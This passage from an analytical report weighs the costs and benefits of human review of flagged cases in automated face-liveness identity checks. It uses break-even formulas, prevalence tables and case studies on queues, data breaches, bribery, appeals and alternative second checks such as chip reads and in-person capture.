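| Reviewers decide every case | 95% | 1,000,000 | 50 | 49,950 |
| Software or reviewer may reject | 65% | 994,022 | 6 | 352,897 |
| Software or reviewer may reject | 95% | 994,022 | 1 | 54,695 |

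Reviewers who are right 65% of the time clear about 3,250 genuine users whom the software flagged, but they also clear 344 attacks that it flagged. If they can also reject cases that the software passed, they catch about 11 of the 17 attacks it missed but wrongly reject about 348,000 additional genuine users.

These accuracies are illustrative and come from different tasks. DHS tested the software on photos, screens and masks, while 65% is roughly the average accuracy of the professionals who judged pairs of photos for morphs in 2022. Only the best of them reached 95%. The table also assumes that reviewers do as well on images that fool the software as on any others.

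In practice, reviewers would reject far fewer people. If suspicion scores follow bell curves, a reviewer with the same skill who flags only 1% of genuine users catches 6% of attacks. Among the passed cases, this reviewer would catch one of the 17 missed attacks and reject about 9,940 genuine users.

### When releasing flagged cases pays

Let D be the number of attacks the software flags and F the number of genuine users it flags. A reviewer with miss rate m and false alarm rate f releases D × m attacks and F × (1 − f) genuine users. Before staff costs, review pays only if the released attacks cost less than the avoided rejections were worth:

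D × m × cost of an admitted attack < F × (1 − f) × cost of a wrongful rejection

Rearranging gives the break-even point:

cost of an admitted attack ÷ cost of a wrongful rejection < F(1 − f) ÷ (Dm)

For the 65% reviewers, the right-hand side is (4,995 × 0.65) ÷ (983 × 0.35), or about 9.4, so an admitted attack must do less than 9.4 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. For the 95% reviewers, the limit is about 97 times.

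Suppose an admitted attack costs the bank €2,000 and a wrongful rejection €100, a ratio of 20. Reviewers with 65% accuracy would cost the bank about €363,000, even if they were unpaid. Reviewers with 95% accuracy would save it about €376,000 before their pay, or €63 per flagged case, so employing them would be worthwhile if each review cost less than that.

A bank with only average reviewers can still raise the break-even above 9.4 by telling them to release a case only on strong evidence. On the same bell curves, a reviewer who releases 5% of attacks would release 19% of genuine users. The break-even would then be about 19, and the bank would admit 66 attacks in total. But about 4,040 genuine users would still be rejected, so customers would lose most of the benefit.

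The bank can also apply the formula separately to weak (lower-scoring) and strong (higher-scoring) flags. Suppose the weak flags contain 100 attacks and 4,000 genuine users, and the strong flags contain the rest. For the 65% reviewers, the break-even cost ratio is about 74 for the weak flags and 2 for the strong ones. At a cost ratio of 20, they should review only the weak flags.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model the same trade-off for alerts about computer intrusions. Their simulated analyst confirms 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. As the share of alerts under review rises from 12% to 100%, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. They conclude that reviewing some alerts is better than reviewing none or all. Their equations don't support this if the cost of each error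 and each review is fixed. Both rates change linearly with the share reviewed, so one of the two extremes is always at least as good as partial review. Partial review becomes the best choice when staff select alerts by score, which the model leaves out.

Reviewing cases the software has passed reverses the trade-off, because it catches attacks but creates wrongful rejections. It is worthwhile only if one admitted attack does more harm than about 31,000 wrongful rejections for the 65% reviewers, or about 3,100 for the 95% reviewers. An attacker who gets a bank account will rarely do that much harm, but one who gets a passport might, if they are dangerous enough.

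### More attacks make releases riskier

The software's error rates are the same in every row, but the break-even point changes a great deal with prevalence, because prevalence determines how many of the flagged cases are attacks.

| Attacks per million | Flags that are correct | Break-even, 65% reviewers | Break-even, 95% reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 94 | 966 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 9.4 | 97 |
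| 10,000 | 67% | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| 50,000 | 91% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

At 10,000 attacks per million, the 65% reviewers release more attacks than they do genuine users. An agency that responds to a wave of fraud by sending more flagged cases to the same staff, with the same power to release them, could let more fraud through. German video identification providers have put their fraud rates at 5% to 10%, which would place them in the bottom row or beyond it. They would need very good reviewers or a second check of another kind.

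Review is more valuable when the software is weak. DHS reports that the median liveness system in its 2025 test passed 96% of genuine users and caught 53% of attempts with the most successful attack. With 1,000 such attacks per million, the system would flag 530 of them along with 39,960 genuine users, and the break-even for the 65% reviewers would be 140. The reviewers would release 186 attacks in addition to the 470 the software missed, but they would also clear nearly 26,000 of the flagged genuine users.

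### The images that software gets wrong

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested it for face matching in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people that four commercial algorithms, set to different levels of strictness, had wrongly matched. The volunteers did not see the algorithms' answers.

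When an algorithm was set to wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of its false matches. At settings a hundred times stricter, they accepted 21%. A stricter algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the strangers it still confuses look more alike to people too. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, but the team had chosen those the algorithms scored lowest.

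The volunteers' error rates also differed nearly twofold between the four algorithms, which were about equally accurate on their own. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Clothier et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in candidate lists. Newer, more accurate matchers returned strangers who were more convincing as matches, and examiners did worse whether or not the right person was on the list.

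If attack detection works the same way, the 17 attacks that a good detector misses will be harder than average for people to spot, and expecting them to catch 11 is optimistic. The genuine users it flags are harder cases too, so a bank should measure m and f on the cases its own detector flags, and again when it changes the detector.

The low-prevalence effect should make people who review passed cases more likely to miss an attack, since only about one in 58,000 of those cases is one. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on fake identity cards, the effect appeared even when the rarer kind of face pair made up 20% of the total. The paper puts the real share of travellers with a fake card below 1% and predicts larger errors at that rate.

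### Queues and staff

The best passive system in the DHS test took 2.3 seconds per check. If a reviewer takes five minutes per case, reviewing the flagged cases in the example would take about 500 hours, and reviewing all one million would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 full-time staff for a year. Those staff would also have to be on duty when applicants arrive.

Human review of flagged cases can cause long waits, as it did at the US company ID.me in 2021. The company checked identities for state unemployment agencies and sent people who failed the automated process to a video call with its staff. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that 10% to 15% of users were sent to a call. In April 2021, the average wait was four hours or more in 14 of 21 states, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. ID.me had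 removed the option to book an appointment because it was "hindering efficiency".

At that rate, a million applications would produce at least 100,000 calls, compared with about 6,000 flags in the example. ID.me was checking more than liveness, so a bank that counts only its liveness flags will hire too few people. ID.me later had staff look at failed selfies and documents before sending anyone to a call. It told AARP that early results showed 18% fewer users needed a call, but didn't say how many impostors the extra step let through.

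### Private images and bribes

Review gives more people access to customers' faces and identity documents. In October 2025 the social media platform Discord said hackers might have obtained the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. A vendor had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages, according to The Record. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord blamed a breach at the support company 5CA. Proton, which sells privacy software, reports that 5CA denied that it had handled the IDs or that anyone had hacked its systems.

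Full automation removes the reviewers, but the bank may still store the images on a server, where a hacker can steal them. Deleting the images after the automatic decision reduces this risk but leaves the bank with nothing to show a reviewer if the customer appeals.

Staff can also sell their access. Criminals bribed overseas support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for the records of tens of thousands of customers, and Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the breach could cost the company up to $400 million. Coinbase told customers that the data could include images of their identity documents, which could help attackers make new spoofs. Police in India arrested a former agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

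A bribed employee can help commit fraud as well as leak data. The US Justice Department announced a guilty plea by a bank employee named Lam, who took at least $155,000 in bribes, bribed an employee at another bank, and facilitated $3.4 million in fraud losses. Those losses come to about $22 for every dollar Lam took in bribes, so criminals can afford to pay large bribes.

These cases involved support and bank staff, not people who screen for spoofs, but a reviewer who can release flagged cases could sell approvals in a similar way. A reviewer who can only add rejections has much less to sell, because the attack must still get past the software. A bank can assign cases at random and require a second person to approve each release. It can't detect corruption from its average error rates, because a bribed reviewer may handle all but a few cases correctly.

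### Repeated attempts and unfamiliar attacks

Software gives the same file the same score every time, whereas the result of a human review depends on which reviewer gets the case. Consistency is fairer to applicants, but it also means an attack that works once will probably keep working until the developer changes the software.

An attacker can exploit this by altering a fake slightly after each rejection. If every attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of succeeding, a limit of three attempts would hold the attacker's overall chance to 5%, but an attacker who learns from the rejections would do better. Human review doesn't prevent repeated attempts either. The man arrested in Murcia made 38 on video calls with staff.

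Limits on attempts also lock out genuine users. Tim Weaver, a gig worker in Las Vegas, told Motherboard that ID.me's face check rejected him three times without giving a reason and then locked him out. If failures were independent, a 0.5% false alarm rate would reject one genuine user in eight million three times in a row. But people retry with the same face, phone and dim lighting, so a second failure is much more likely than the first.

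Human reviewers can notice things the software was not trained to find, an advantage the calculations leave out. The iMARS project asked 20 agencies in 19 countries about morphs. About half had never found one, and the others had found between one and five. People made most of those finds, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. But few agencies were running morph detectors, so often no software could have found the morphs first. In the overview *The iMARS Project*, Ong-de Jong (2025), an adviser at the Dutch interior ministry, says that algorithms outperform human observers at detecting morphs and that training significantly reduces people's errors, but gives no figures.

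Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks are of a new type that the software always accepts. If reviewers check a random 1% of passed cases (about 9,900 cases) and recognise the new attack 65% of the time, they have a 48% chance of catching at least one. One catch could be enough for the developer to retrain the detector and for the bank to look for the other attacks. But reviewers who are right only 65% of the time would also raise about 3,500 false alarms in the sample, and the real attack would be hard to pick out among them.

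### People who cannot get back in

The harm from a wrongful rejection varies greatly. A customer rejected by one bank may be able to try another, but someone claiming unemployment benefit has no other agency to apply to. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes a Texas gig worker, Lucy, who was on food stamps when the state denied her unemployment benefit because she had failed its automated identity check. For such an agency, a wrongful rejection can easily do more harm than an admitted attack, and then even the 65% reviewers in the example are worth using.

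A company's assurance that people review its decisions doesn't settle whether a user had a fair hearing. Uber Eats removed the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang in 2021, citing "continued mismatches" in his selfies. The EHRC, the British equality watchdog that helped fund his case, says his removal followed a failed recognition check and an automated process. Uber told BBC News, in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, that its checks include "robust human review". It also denies that automated face verification caused him to lose access, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. Uber later paid Manjang a settlement, so no court tested whether the software was biased.

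A British union says at least 35 other Uber drivers lost their accounts through similar mistakes. Uber rejects the claims and says drivers can choose a check by at least two human experts, according to IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software*. These disputes, like Lucy's and Weaver's, concern face matching or the whole identity check, not liveness alone. A person locked out by a liveness flag would face the same problem and might not know which check had failed.

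The law gives some rejected applicants a right to a human decision. Appeals also have a practical advantage over routine review, because they change which cases reviewers see. Suppose 60% of wrongly rejected users appeal but only 10% of rejected attackers do. Reviewers who are 65% accurate would then rescue 1,948 genuine users and let through 34 attacks, which raises the break-even from 9.4 to about 57. If attackers learn that appeals often succeed, more of them will appeal and the advantage will shrink. Appeals would also leave 3,047 genuine users rejected, two-thirds of them because they never appealed. The users who don't appeal may well be those with the least time, confidence or internet access.

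### A different second check

The bank could ask a flagged user to come to a branch or hold an identity card with a chip against the phone, instead of having a reviewer look at the same selfie. The same formula covers these checks if m is the share of flagged attackers who pass and f is the share of flagged genuine users who fail or give up. The chip and branch rates in this table are invented, since nobody appears to have published measured ones.

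| Second check on flagged users | m | f | Attacks admitted | Genuine users rejected | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by eye, 65% | 35% | 35% | 361 | 1,748 | 9.4 |
| Chip read | 20% | 30% | 214 | 1,499 | 18 |
| In-person capture | 2% | 30% | 37 | 1,499 | 178 |
| Review by eye, 95% | 5% | 5% | 66 | 250 | 97 |

A branch visit leads to fewer admitted attacks and fewer wrongful rejections than the average reviewer, even if three in ten genuine users never turn up. It is a better choice than the excellent reviewer only if one admitted attack does more harm than about 42 wrongful rejections.

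The chip read stops attackers who have only a picture of the victim's card, but not those who have the card itself, so a bank shouldn't clear a suspected mask just because the chip read succeeds. The bank could also compare the face again, this time with the signed photo from the chip, but a good mask of the victim might pass that check too, and the photo could be a morph if the passport office accepted one.

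Photographing the card again is a poor substitute for reading its chip. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that DHS tested seven systems that judge documents from images. Only one met the security target, and a different one met the goal for ease of use.

In-person capture works best against injected video and uploaded fakes, which applicants can't use in person. They can still wear masks, so branch staff need to look for them deliberately. Staff can also take bribes. Courthouse News reports federal charges against two employees of New York's licensing department, accused of taking part in a ring that sold more than 200 licences and other documents under stolen identities for $7,000 to $10,000 each.

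The larger difficulty is the distance people may have to travel. Ngan and Grother assume that trusted sites are widely available when they suggest this step, and warn that a cautious threshold will send many people there needlessly. New Jersey offered unemployment claimants an in-person check through another company, and its average wait for an ID.me call in April 2021 was six minutes. New Jersey may have differed from other states in other ways, but an in-person option should at least shorten the queue for calls.

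The US Social Security Administration has gone the other way, moving identity checks online while shrinking its field offices, according to Biometric Update's *Social Security Administration's digital wall will deny access to beneficiaries*. Each closed office raises f for the people who lived near it. Blind and low-vision Americans met barriers in both online and in-person checks, according to a study based partly on 219 Reddit posts and reported in Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems*. Such posts can't show how often these checks fail blind users, but an agency could find out by including them when it measures f.
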